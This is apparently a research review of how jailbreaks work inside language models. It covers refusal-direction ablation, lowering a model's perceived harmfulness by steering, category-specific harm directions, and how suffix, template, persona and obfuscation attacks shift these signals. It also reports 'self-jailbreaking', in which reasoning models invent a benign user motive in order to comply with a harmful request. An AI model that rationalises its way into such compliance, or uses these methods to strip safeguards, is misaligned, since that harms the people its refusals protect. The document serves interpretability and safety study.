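Lowering perceived harmfulness alone produced more harmful answers in every model and on both sets of prompts, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer than a quarter of the prompts, compared with 80% or more when refusal was the target. Mistral gave them to nearly all the prompts, but it is a weak test because it had already answered about half before any intervention.

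Wu and colleagues write that suppressing recognition fails on Llama and Qwen, yet it reaches 94% in their results, the highest figure for Qwen on JailbreakBench. Of the Qwen results, only the one on MaliciousInstruct fits their description, with 44% against 94% for suppressing refusal alone.

Suppressing both signals is not consistently better than suppressing refusal alone. It did better on JailbreakBench in Llama and Mistral but worse on both sets in Qwen. Wu and colleagues set aside 50 prompts for testing, and at that sample size a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The gap between 80% and 90% could therefore be noise, though the gap between 14% and 90% for Llama is far too large to be.

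Wu and colleagues suggest that hiding the harmful intent makes the model less able to write a coherent response. Their success rate can't confirm this, because a response that Llama Guard labels safe may be a refusal, a reply to a harmless reading of the prompt, or gibberish. For Llama on JailbreakBench, these three kinds make up 76% of the responses.

Continued refusal plausibly explains at least some of them. In early layers, the recognition and execution axes point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity of about −0.9). Wu and colleagues point out that subtracting the refusal signal there also strengthens the harmful-content signal. By the same reasoning, subtracting the recognition signal there would strengthen refusal. Whether this happened depends on which layers the intervention affected most.

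There is also evidence that the recognition axis contains some of the request's content. When Wu and colleagues looked for the vocabulary items closest to the axis, they found words for forbidden topics, such as "victim", in Llama and Mistral, and on the procedural prompts the axis shifted towards "ways" and "methods". Subtracting such a vector could remove part of what the user asked about, which would favour a harmless reading.

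In another experiment, they disabled the refusal heads and strengthened recognition on harmful prompts. The model never refused, and its answers became more explicit and toxic as the recognition signal grew. If the reverse also holds, a model with weaker recognition would give milder answers and be less useful to someone who wanted the harmful content. Steering in opposite directions doesn't always have opposite effects, so this needs its own test.

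In an earlier paper, *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, Xu and colleagues (2024) treated safety as a concept that a linear classifier can read from a model's activations, and steered the activations of harmful prompts towards the side classified as safe. This appears to change the model's judgment of harm, but Wu and colleagues object that such methods assume a single harm direction, and that this direction mixes recognizing harm with refusing.

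The objection is serious because harm and refusal coincide on most ordinary prompts. Successful steering along the classifier's direction would therefore show that the model can be made to comply, but not whether the harm signal or the refusal signal was responsible.

Wu and colleagues report the same six figures for Xu and colleagues' method as for suppressing recognition and refusal together, so the two rows probably describe the same runs. The figure of 89% also cannot be a share of 50 prompts, which suggests that this row came from a different sample. If the rows are the same, the result for "both" describes a direction that mixes the two signals, not the removal of two signals that had first been separated.

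### How refusal ablation compares

Researchers have tested refusal ablation much more often than lowering perceived harmfulness, but some of the headline figures measure only how often the model doesn't refuse. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, ablation cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusals from 68% to 20%, so the attack success rate, which is 100% minus the refusal rate, rose from 32% to 80%.

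The judge, GPT-4o, sorted responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. Its instructions define a direct answer as any direct attempt to respond, and it did not score whether answers were harmful or useful, so the 80% is best read as an upper limit on compliance. A second table in the same paper lists a refusal rate of 65% before ablation and the same 20% afterwards.

Arditi and colleagues had been more careful about this in 2024. They tested ablation on the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench and reported separate refusal and safety scores, so a reply that merely avoided refusal phrases did not automatically count as unsafe.

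*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives a more carefully measured comparison. It scores answers to 487 held-out prompts with StrongREJECT and treats a mean score below 0.4 as a refusal. Incomplete answers get a score of 0, so they can't inflate the result. Ablating a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt cut the share of low-scoring answers from 93.4% to 7.0% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 60.0% to 8.5% in Qwen3-8B.

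Most of these answers must have contained real help, since gibberish or an answer to a harmless question would have scored low. Removing refusal therefore makes these models comply. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of suppressing recognition alone with a safety label rather than a helpfulness grade, so their figures don't show that lowering perceived harmfulness also produces compliance.

### Reasoning that lowers perceived harmfulness

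Perceived harmfulness can also fall without anyone steering it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models that developers had trained further on harmless mathematics, code or science problems. On 313 harmful prompts, the original models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time.

In many of these cases, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the request was illegal, then justified complying by assuming that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction, although the prompt contained no such information. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounts for roughly 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model.

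They examined 102 such cases in one model, s1.1-7B. To measure perceived harmfulness, they instructed the model to classify questions as safe or as unsafe and computed a direction from the difference in activations. They similarly built a compliance direction from responses that helped or refused. Both directions come from the model's responses rather than the last instruction token, so they are not Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions.

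Whenever the model wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence, Yong and Bach also had it rewrite the sentence until a judge model found no self-jailbreaking in it. They kept everything before the sentence the same, so any difference between the two versions should come from the sentence.

| Change after the sentence | Compliance score | Perceived harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking sentence | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
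| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The self-jailbreaking sentence lowers perceived harmfulness, while the rewritten one leaves it roughly unchanged. But compliance rises at the same moment, so the comparison can't show that the fall in perceived harmfulness causes the harmful answer. A sentence such as "maybe it's for a story" could change the model's judgment of harm and its willingness to help separately.

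Before steering, about 90% of the answers gave at least an outline of how to carry out the request. When Yong and Bach raised perceived harmfulness just after the self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often, and increasingly so with stronger steering. So, at least in this model, perceived harmfulness can still affect the decision late in the chain of thought.

A strong enough push might make the model refuse everything, so a test of restored refusal also needs harmless requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested both kinds of request on Qwen2.5-1.5B under a prefill attack. At the best settings, adding the harm direction brought refusals of harmful requests back to between 71% and 83%, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. The models and directions differ from Yong and Bach's, so this doesn't refute their result. It does show that restored refusals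 may reflect a general push towards refusing rather than a recovered judgment about the particular request.

Two other findings suggest that lowering perceived harmfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance. The further training had already made s1.1-7B more compliant at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. When Yong and Bach added safety reasoning examples to the training data, the new model refused over 95% of harmful requests, although about 37% of its safe answers still contained self-jailbreaking sentences. Its compliance score had fallen, so the same kind of rationalization no longer led to a harmful answer. This would show refusal despite lower perceived harmfulness if those sentences still had that effect in the retrained model, which seems likely but is an assumption.

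When asked directly, the reasoning models still classified 95% to 99% of the harmful prompts as unsafe. This is compatible with a fall in perceived harmfulness, because the classification question came straight after the prompt, before the model could invent a harmless motive. A model's judgment of a request can evidently change within one response, so an experimenter who measures it only at the start could miss the change.

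### Steering for harmless purposes

Developers sometimes steer a model to make it more useful, without intending to change its judgment of harm. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two such cases. In one, they used only harmless instructions to steer models towards compliance, so that the models would refuse fewer harmless requests. In the other, they steered models to answer in JSON, a structured data format.

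Both kinds of steering made the models less safe on 400 harmful prompts. Compliance steering raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B. JSON steering, which has no obvious connection to safety, raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B. These rates include only answers that a classifier judged both harmful and relevant to the request, not every answer that failed to refuse.

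Xiong and colleagues then tested whether the steered models represented harmful prompts as less harmful. They plotted the activations from a late layer in two dimensions and drew a line between the harmful and harmless prompts. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side of the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%.

The plot is weak evidence for a change in perceived harmfulness. It uses t-SNE, a method that reduces thousands of dimensions to two while trying to keep close neighbours together. t-SNE does not preserve larger distances, so a line drawn in the plot need not correspond to any boundary the model uses. The two clusters may also differ in refusal, particularly in a late layer.

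A more direct check follows from a formula that Xiong and colleagues themselves give. If a classifier scores harmfulness as $w \cdot h$, adding a steering vector $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the score to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The second term is the change in perceived harmfulness, which a researcher can calculate in the full space without drawing a plot. It can measure harmfulness specifically only if $w$ comes from data in which harm and refusal don't coincide.

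Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer. A response that begins with "Sure" or an opening bracket tends to continue as an answer, however harmful the model judges the request to be. This could explain much of the increase in harmful answers even if the model's judgment of harm did not change, and the explanation fits JSON steering especially well.

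### Producing harmful content as a separate capacity

Even if lowering perceived harmfulness removes the obstacle to answering, the model still has to produce the answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models produce harmful answers with the same weights they use to detect, explain and refuse harm. The researchers deleted selected weights and measured which abilities got worse.

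To select the weights, they collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of each model and estimated how much each weight contributed to them. For a weight $W_{ij}$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is lower when the model finds the harmful answer more probable, the score is

$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I$, where $I$ is the weight's score, its value times its gradient. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less probable. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

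Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B by deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights. The models could still largely recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, and they could still refuse. Impairing refusal instead left the models' ability to generate harmful answers intact. The weights identified for generating harmful answers, recognizing harmful requests, explaining the harm and refusing hardly overlapped.

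The separation isn't perfect. The pruned models refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about finance, and lost some ability to follow instructions. They also tended to refuse when asked to detect or explain harm, so Orgad and colleagues had to write the opening of the answer to test whether the models could still do so.

Orgad and colleagues pruned a model, damaging the weights that produce harmful answers. When they also removed refusal, the model often responded to harmful requests with incoherent or degenerate text because of that damage. A model that cannot refuse can therefore still fail to comply. Steering doesn't change the weights, so lowering perceived harmfulness in an intact model should not cause the same damage.

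The effect of lowering perceived harmfulness depends on what normally activates the generation weights. If they respond to the content of the request, a model that perceives less harm should be able to write as detailed an answer as before. If they depend partly on the model recognizing that the content is harmful, lowering that recognition could leave them less active, and the answer might be vague or drift to something safer. Orgad and colleagues found that a model can still recognize harmful content after its generation weights are deleted, but they did not steer perceived harmfulness, so their experiments don't show whether a model can still generate harmful content when it recognizes less harm.

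### Whether the compliance reads more naturally

A search of preprints found no experiment that directly compares how natural a model's answers sound when it complies because its perception of harm was lowered and when it complies because its refusal was lowered. The expectation that lowering perceived harmfulness gives more natural answers therefore rests on indirect evidence about when models add warnings.

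Some of that evidence suggests that weakening a model's recognition of harm might remove its warnings, since strengthening recognition added them. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, such as story openings that could turn out innocent or sinister, and tested how models read them when recognition was strengthened. Llama took a harmful reading of 42 prompts. It refused in about 4 of those cases and in the rest wrote dark content with warnings. Without steering, its harmful readings came with no warnings.

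The other two models, Mistral and Qwen, interpreted 74 and 96 prompts as harmful, respectively. Both refused over 93% of those prompts, so there were few answers in which a warning could appear. The prompts were also deliberately ambiguous, and a plainly harmful request may draw warnings because of its wording even when the harmfulness signal is low.

However, an example from Yong and Bach differs from the fluent compliance that one might have predicted. After its reasoning had lowered perceived harmfulness, s1.1-7B began its final answer by calling the request illegal and unethical, then gave the steps anyway under the pretext of education or satire. This is a single case, and perceived harmfulness may have fallen without disappearing.

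A fair comparison would have to use requests that the model fulfils under both interventions. For example, a model might fulfil only the mildest quarter of a set of requests when perceived harmfulness is lowered, but nearly all of them when refusal is ablated. The first group of answers would then probably contain fewer warnings because the requests were milder, even if neither intervention affected how the model writes.

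## Harmfulness directions for different categories of harm

The experiments on lowering perceived harmfulness treated harm as a single property. But a request for racist abuse and a request for help with phishing are harmful for different reasons, and a model may represent them differently. If part of the harmfulness signal is specific to one category, someone with access to the weights might lower only that part. The model would then answer requests in that category but still refuse other harmful requests.

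Such a jailbreak could be hard to notice. Suppose a safety test contains equal numbers of requests from 11 categories, and a model that used to refuse all of them now answers every request in one category. Its overall refusal rate would fall by only about 9 percentage points.

### What a confined jailbreak would require

Suppose a request's perceived harmfulness is the sum of a general part $G$, shared by all harmful requests, and a part $S$ specific to its category of harm. The model refuses whenever $G + S$ exceeds 3. A hateful request and a phishing request each have $G = 2$ and $S = 2$, so the model refuses both. Removing the part specific to hate lowers the hateful request to 2, so the model answers it, while the phishing request stays at 4 and is still refused. Removing the general part instead would lower both requests to 2, and the model would answer both.

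The specific part also has to be necessary for refusal. If the model refused everything above 1, it would still refuse the hateful request at 2, because the general part would be enough by itself.

A refusal signal that all categories share has no category-specific part for an attacker to remove. Ablating it stops the model from refusing both hateful requests and phishing requests. An attacker could limit the effect by ablating the signal only on chosen prompts, but the limit would then come from the choice of prompts rather than from the model's own representation of harm.

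### How much the category directions differ

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each of the 11 categories in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions. In Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories. For the refusal directions, the average was 0.89.

A cosine of 0.6 still implies a lot of common structure. Suppose all the category directions have the same length, and each consists of a shared vector $g$ plus a specific vector $r$ at right angles to $g$ and to every other category's specific vector. The cosine between any two categories $a$ and $b$ is then the shared fraction of the squared length:

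$$\cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert r\rVert^2}$$

In this simplified picture, 60% of the squared length of a harmfulness direction is shared and 40% is specific to its category. For refusal, only 11% is specific. Subtracting the whole hate direction from a phishing request would move the request 60% as far along the phishing direction as subtracting the phishing direction itself. The full direction for a category is therefore a poor candidate for a jailbreak confined to that category, and the specific part is a better one.

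The difference between 0.6 and 0.89 may also have causes other than harm. Questions about hate and questions about phishing differ in topic, which probably affects the activations at the last instruction token. At the last post-instruction token, the model is about to produce much the same apology whatever the topic. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that activations vary along far fewer dimensions just before the reply, which is another reason to expect more similar directions there.

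Harmfulness directions varied by category in all three models in the study, and they were more clearly separated in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in the older Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more capable models may distinguish kinds of harm more finely, but three models from two families are too few to establish this trend.

### Changing judgments about hateful requests

Zhao and colleagues then used the reply inversion test, in which the model answers whether a request could cause harm. For requests in the hate, harassment and violence category, they subtracted one category's harmfulness direction at a time. The table gives the share of requests that Qwen2 then judged harmless.

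| Direction subtracted | Hateful requests judged harmless |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The choice of category clearly matters, but the adult content direction worked as well as the hate direction. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model may represent harm in the two categories similarly. An attacker who lowered the harmfulness signal for one category might therefore affect the other too.

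The low figure for political campaigning is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues steered with the raw difference in means, without scaling the vectors to equal length. Many requests about political campaigning are only mildly objectionable, so the average harmful and harmless activations may be closer together and the vector shorter. A short vector would change few judgments in any category. Testing the political campaigning direction on requests about political campaigning would help show whether the direction is weak or specific to that category.

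The average of eleven directions with equal length and pairwise cosines of 0.6 is also about 20% shorter than each of them, which could account for some of the drop to 52%. Each figure comes from the layer where that direction had its largest effect, rather than from a fixed layer.

The experiment tests which directions change the model's judgments about hateful requests. A jailbreak confined to hateful requests depends on the hate direction leaving judgments about other categories unchanged, but Zhao and colleagues report results only for hateful requests. All four figures also measure changes in judgment, and the model never had to answer the requests.

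### Removing what the categories share

A better test isolates the part of a category's direction that is specific to that category. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, did this for the 11 CatQA categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

They first controlled for topic by pairing each harmful prompt with a similarly worded harmless one, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. They built 100 pairs for each category, with 20 from each of its five subcategories, and another 100 drawn about evenly from all categories.

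Some pairs match less closely than the tomato example. One harmful prompt is a request for a plan to put all one's savings into a single meme stock, and its harmless partner is a request for an overview of why diversification reduces risk. The two differ in the kind of text requested as well as in harm, so the vector for financial advice may still reflect some differences in content.

For each set of pairs, Park and colleagues took the difference in means at the last instruction token in every layer. This gave a vector $v_c$ for each category $c$ and a general harm vector $v_g$ from the mixed set. They then subtracted the part of $v_c$ that lies along $v_g$:

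$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

The calculation is the same as in ablation, applied to a direction instead of an activation. The resulting category residual, $\tilde v_c$, is orthogonal to the general harm direction in that layer.

A category residual may not be specific to one category. If several categories differ from the average in the same way, removing $v_g$ would leave that shared difference in all their residuals. This could be true of hate and adult content, since one substituted so well for the other in Qwen2.

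### What category residuals do to harmless requests

Park and colleagues added the residuals to harmless instructions from Alpaca and ran two tests. In the first, an adapted inversion test, they counted how often the model's answer changed to "Certainly", meaning that the instruction could cause harm. In the second, they gave the model the instruction directly and searched its answer for refusal phrases.

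Adding the residuals for hate and for adult content changed the most judgments in all three models. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none. The categories ranked very similarly across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals contain harmfulness, while others mostly reflect the category's topic.

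The categories that caused refusals varied more between models, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. The adult content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but came only fifth in Llama. Within each model, residuals that changed more judgments generally caused more refusals too, although Qwen had a clear exception:

| Residual added in Qwen 2.5 7B | Increase in harmful judgments | Harmless requests refused |
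|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

The hate residual made the model judge many harmless instructions to be harmful but hardly ever made it refuse. This agrees with the weak refusals that Zhao and colleagues obtained from the harmfulness direction in Qwen2.

The difference in refusals rests on very few cases. All four percentages are consistent with a sample of 99 prompts, in which the hate residual would have caused one refusal and the illegal-activity residual seven. That difference could be partly chance, but the gap in judgments, more than 55 points, is too large to be explained by chance. Park and colleagues repeated their experiments on a second set of 100 prompts and got similar results overall.

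Park and colleagues steered only the instruction tokens in the inversion test, but in the refusal test they also steered the template tokens. They used a steering strength of 0.6 for Qwen and 0.25 for the other two models, because the lower strength had little effect on Qwen. The sizes of the effects are therefore not comparable across models.

These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because Park and colleagues added residuals to harmless requests, whereas a jailbreak would subtract them from harmful ones. If subtracting a residual had as large an effect as adding it, the hate residual would be an unpromising target in Qwen, where it has little influence on refusal. But a signal that is too weak to cause refusal by itself could still be necessary when other signals are present. In the earlier illustration, $S = 2$ alone is below the threshold of 3, but removing it from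 the hateful request still ends the refusal.

### How a residual at right angles to general harm can raise it later

Park and colleagues also tested whether a category residual stays separate from general harm in later layers. They added a residual at the last instruction token in one layer, then measured the cosine similarity between each later layer's activations and that layer's general harm vector. As a control, they did the same with five random directions that, like the residual, were at right angles to general harm in the layer where they added them.

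Most category residuals increased the later cosine similarity with general harm by more than the random directions did. Adding the residual in the middle or later layers usually had the largest effect, and the effect grew with steering strength. At the highest strength, the added vector was 60% as long as the activation.

This is possible because the residual is at right angles to the general harm direction at one layer, but a later layer can respond to the residual by adding a component along that direction. For example, suppose the first number in an activation records general harm, the second records the part specific to hate, and a later layer increases the first number by any amount by which the second exceeds 1. A harmless request at (0, 0.5) passes through unchanged. Adding a residual of (0, 2) moves it to (0, 2.5), where general harm is still 0. The later layer then adds 1.5 to the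 first number, giving (1.5, 2.5), which has a cosine of about 0.51 with the general harm direction.

The general harm vector can also change from layer to layer. The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so a vector at right angles to the general harm vector in layer 10 may overlap with the one in layer 20, even if no layer in between responds to it. The measurement does not distinguish this overlap from an effect produced by the layers in between. Given the random control, accidental overlap is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the harm vectors could still rotate systematically across layers.

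How later layers use the residual determines whether a jailbreak would stay confined to one category. In the example, subtracting (0, 2) from a phishing request at (4, 0.5) moves it to (4, −1.5). The later layer adds nothing before or after the subtraction, so the request keeps its general harm. If the later layer instead added half of the second number to the first, whatever its size, the same subtraction would lower general harm by 1 for every request. An intervention that affects only one category in the layer where it is applied could therefore affect the others by the end of the network.

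### Evidence that harm is mostly one direction

Other work on the same taxonomy found much less difference between categories. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier (a probe) for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories in Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe learned to separate 10 harmful prompts from 10 harmless Alpaca prompts using the attention term's output, and its weights defined a direction.

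To find out how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy, they used singular value decomposition, which finds the vector that best captures a set of directions, then the next best at right angles to it, and so on. Each vector has a singular value $\sigma_k$, whose square measures how much of the set it captures. Together, the first $m$ vectors capture the fraction

$$F(m) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2}$$

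The effective rank is the smallest $m$ for which $F(m)$ reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$.

With $\tau$ at 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, meaning that a single direction captured at least 95% of the set's total squared length. If the 55 directions had equal lengths and equal cosines with each other, those cosines would have to be about 0.95 or higher. Under the same assumptions, a single direction would capture only about 64% for eleven directions with cosines of 0.6, the value in Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2 result.

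The design of the probes could explain some of this gap. They all used Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples, so each could learn the same general contrast between CatQA questions and Alpaca instructions. The probes also used attention output at all tokens, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the residual stream at the last instruction token. The two studies also used different models. When Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2, one direction again dominated, but only at a lower value of $\tau$.

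The probe directions differed slightly, but when Shah and colleagues clustered them, the clusters matched CatQA's 11 categories no better than chance. This is some evidence against category-specific directions, although 10 prompts per subcategory may be too few to find them.

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. Erasing one direction evidently leaves a lot of information about harm, so the model might still recognize a category after an attacker ablated that category's main direction.

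Their ablation results support the same conclusion. They removed all 55 directions from Llama at five layers and tested it on 100 harmful prompts. A safety classifier rated 89% of the answers safe before the ablation and 91% after it. Removing all the directions at once did not make the model more likely to give harmful answers, so removing just one this way seems unlikely to jailbreak the model for that category.

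### Whether refusal is really the same for every category

The argument for a confined jailbreak relies on the assumption that categories differ in harmfulness and share a refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues' cosine of 0.89 supports that assumption, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports typical cosines of only 0.4 to 0.6 between the refusal directions it compares in Gemma 2 9B.

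The lower figure comes from a wider range of refusals. The 11 kinds include refusals of incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person, as well as refusals of hate speech and crime. The safety and policy refusals group more closely with one another than with the rest, so the result doesn't contradict the similarity Zhao and colleagues found among categories of harm.

Steering along any of the 11 directions had broadly similar effects. At the highest steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. Differences between the directions are hard to detect when the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, the model still refused at least 91% of harmful prompts, but it refused between 38% and 82% of harmless ones, depending on the direction.

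The directions also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals about its limited abilities, and the directions for inappropriate topics and unqualified advice produced refusals about safety or ethics. The reasons were less consistent in Llama 3 and Qwen.

Ablation and steering gave different results. The researchers collected prompts of all 11 kinds that a model had refused, ablated one direction, and counted how many the model no longer refused.

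| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Unqualified advice | 8.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Ablating Gemma's hate-speech direction seems to have failed even on refusals of hate speech. The pool held 227 prompts that Gemma had refused, so 0.4% is a single prompt. If the ablation had removed most refusals of hate speech, the figure should have been several times higher. Gemma's results therefore don't fit the explanation that the figures for single categories are low because each ablation removes only its own kind of refusal.

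The same paper states that ablating a general safety direction sharply reduced refusals of safety-related prompts, while 30% to 50% of other kinds of refusals remained. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled results for Gemma, where ablating that direction removed only 1.8% of refusals, although about 65% of the pool concerned safety or policy. The two results come from different test prompts, which may explain some of the difference. Neither result shows that refusals of one category of harm can disappear while refusals of another remain.

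### Selective loss of refusals in Gemma

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* comes closer to that result. Besides the change in refusal vocabulary, it reports an ablation experiment on two kinds of prompt that Gemma 2 9B normally refuses. One kind requests harmful content, and the other, called self-reference prompts, asks the model to reveal things such as its hidden instructions. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 250 features associated with each kind, then set one group to zero in layer 20.

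| Features ablated | Harmful prompts refused | Self-reference prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

Each ablation reduced refusals mainly for its own kind of prompt, and ablating random features had no such effect. The researchers chose the features from activations just before the reply, where refusal is strongest. So either refusal is not one fully shared signal in this model, or these two kinds of request trigger it through partly separate routes.

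The drops in refusal overstate how much the model complied. A judge model sorted the answers into formal refusals, deflections (softer ways of not answering) and neither. Ablating the self-reference features cut formal refusals from 65% to 40% but raised deflections from 35% to 50%, so most of the lost refusals became deflections. After ablation of the harmful-content features, the judge still labelled 70% of answers to harmful prompts as refusals and another 5% as deflections.

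Ablating the harmful-content features raised average compliance on harmful prompts by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.50. Ablating the self-reference features raised average compliance on self-reference prompts by 0.20, which is too small to distinguish from no change. The ablation tests used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind.

The selectivity also depended on the layer. Ablating the harmful-content features in layer 31 raised compliance on self-reference prompts too, by 0.65. The researchers suggest that this late layer handles the language of refusal, which the model would need to refuse either kind of prompt. The experiment also doesn't show whether an intervention could separate hate from phishing, because asking for hidden instructions is not a category of harm in the same sense as those two.

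### What a test of a confined jailbreak would measure

None of these experiments demonstrates a jailbreak confined to one category of harm. Zhao et al. and Park et al. show that judgments of harm depend on the category of the direction, and the Gemma study shows that refusal rates can fall for some requests while staying high for others. Nobody in these studies lowered one category's harmfulness signal, asked the model to carry out harmful requests from several categories, and graded the answers.

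That experiment would subtract each category residual from harmful requests in all 11 categories, giving an 11-by-11 table of compliance scores. If each residual jailbreaks the model only for its own category, scores would be high where the residual and request categories match and near the unsteered level elsewhere. Random vectors of equal length would again serve as a control, and comparing the residuals with the full category directions would show whether removing the shared part made the effect more selective.

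Existing results suggest two ways the table might depart from that pattern. Hate and adult content may rise together, since subtracting either direction changed Qwen2's judgment of every hateful request. Malware, fraud and the other categories whose residuals barely affected judgments may show little change even on their own requests, because the model seems to judge them harmful mostly through the general harmfulness direction.

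## Which of the two signals jailbreak prompts suppress

A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request worded so that the model answers it. Jailbreaks work as natural experiments because they can change the harmfulness and refusal signals through text alone. If some jailbreaks lower only the refusal signal, others lower only the harmfulness signal, and the model complies with both kinds, then lowering either signal can probably lead to compliance.

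These experiments are poorly controlled, though. A jailbreak prompt is usually longer than the original request and may change the topic, the format or the role the model is supposed to play. Any of these changes could affect the answer without involving either signal.

### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues measured three types of attack. Adversarial suffixes are optimizer-tuned strings of tokens that an attacker adds after the request. Templates place the request inside a prewritten frame. Persuasion attacks rephrase the request to make it more convincing.

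The researchers scored each jailbreak prompt for harmfulness and refusal in the same way as ordinary requests. Suffix and template attacks generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasion attacks sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too. The table gives the share of successful jailbreak prompts that still had a positive harmfulness score.

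| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

The effect of an attack depends on the model as well as the attack family. Templates left perceived harmfulness above zero in both Llama models, but nearly half of the successful template prompts looked harmless in Qwen2. Persuasion prompts looked harmless 58% of the time in Llama 2 and only 25% of the time in Qwen2.

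For this measurement, Zhao and colleagues added some harder examples to the harmful average, such as harmful requests the model had accepted, because this improved classification. That may have raised the percentages. In a suffix attack, the last instruction token also belongs to the suffix, not the request. Since the table covers only successful attacks, it can't show whether attacks that lower perceived harmfulness succeed more often than others.

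The fall in the refusal score is hard to interpret. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that last-token activations become much less similar to the refusal direction on jailbreak prompts, and concludes that jailbreaks inhibit that direction. But Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreak and harmless prompts may have similar activations at this position simply because the model accepts both. If a direction separates refused from accepted prompts just before the reply, the score along it should be low for almost any prompt the model is about to answer.

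A high harmfulness score on an accepted prompt is more informative, because acceptance doesn't guarantee a high score. It shows that a model can comply with a request it still represents as harmful. This also happens with prefilled replies. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that, with prefilling, the harm signal was as strong on prompts the model answered as on prompts it refused.

### A map of attacks

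Chua and colleagues looked for the layers where an attack could change one signal without the other. They computed a direction for each signal from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen 2.5 7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network and rose sharply only at layer 28.

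They then measured successful prompts from three attacks. Persona framing tells the model to play a character, semantic rewriting uses another model to rephrase the request repeatedly, and code obfuscation hides the request in a programming task. At layer 27 of Llama, the attacks fell in different regions:

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | High | High | Refusal |
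| Persona framing | High | Low | Compliance |
| Semantic rewriting | Below zero | High | Compliance |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low | Compliance |
| Harmless | Low | Low | Compliance |

Persona framing resembles Zhao and colleagues' suffix and template attacks, in which the model still represents the request as harmful but the refusal signal falls. Code obfuscation is less useful for distinguishing the two routes to compliance, because both signals are low and either could be the cause.

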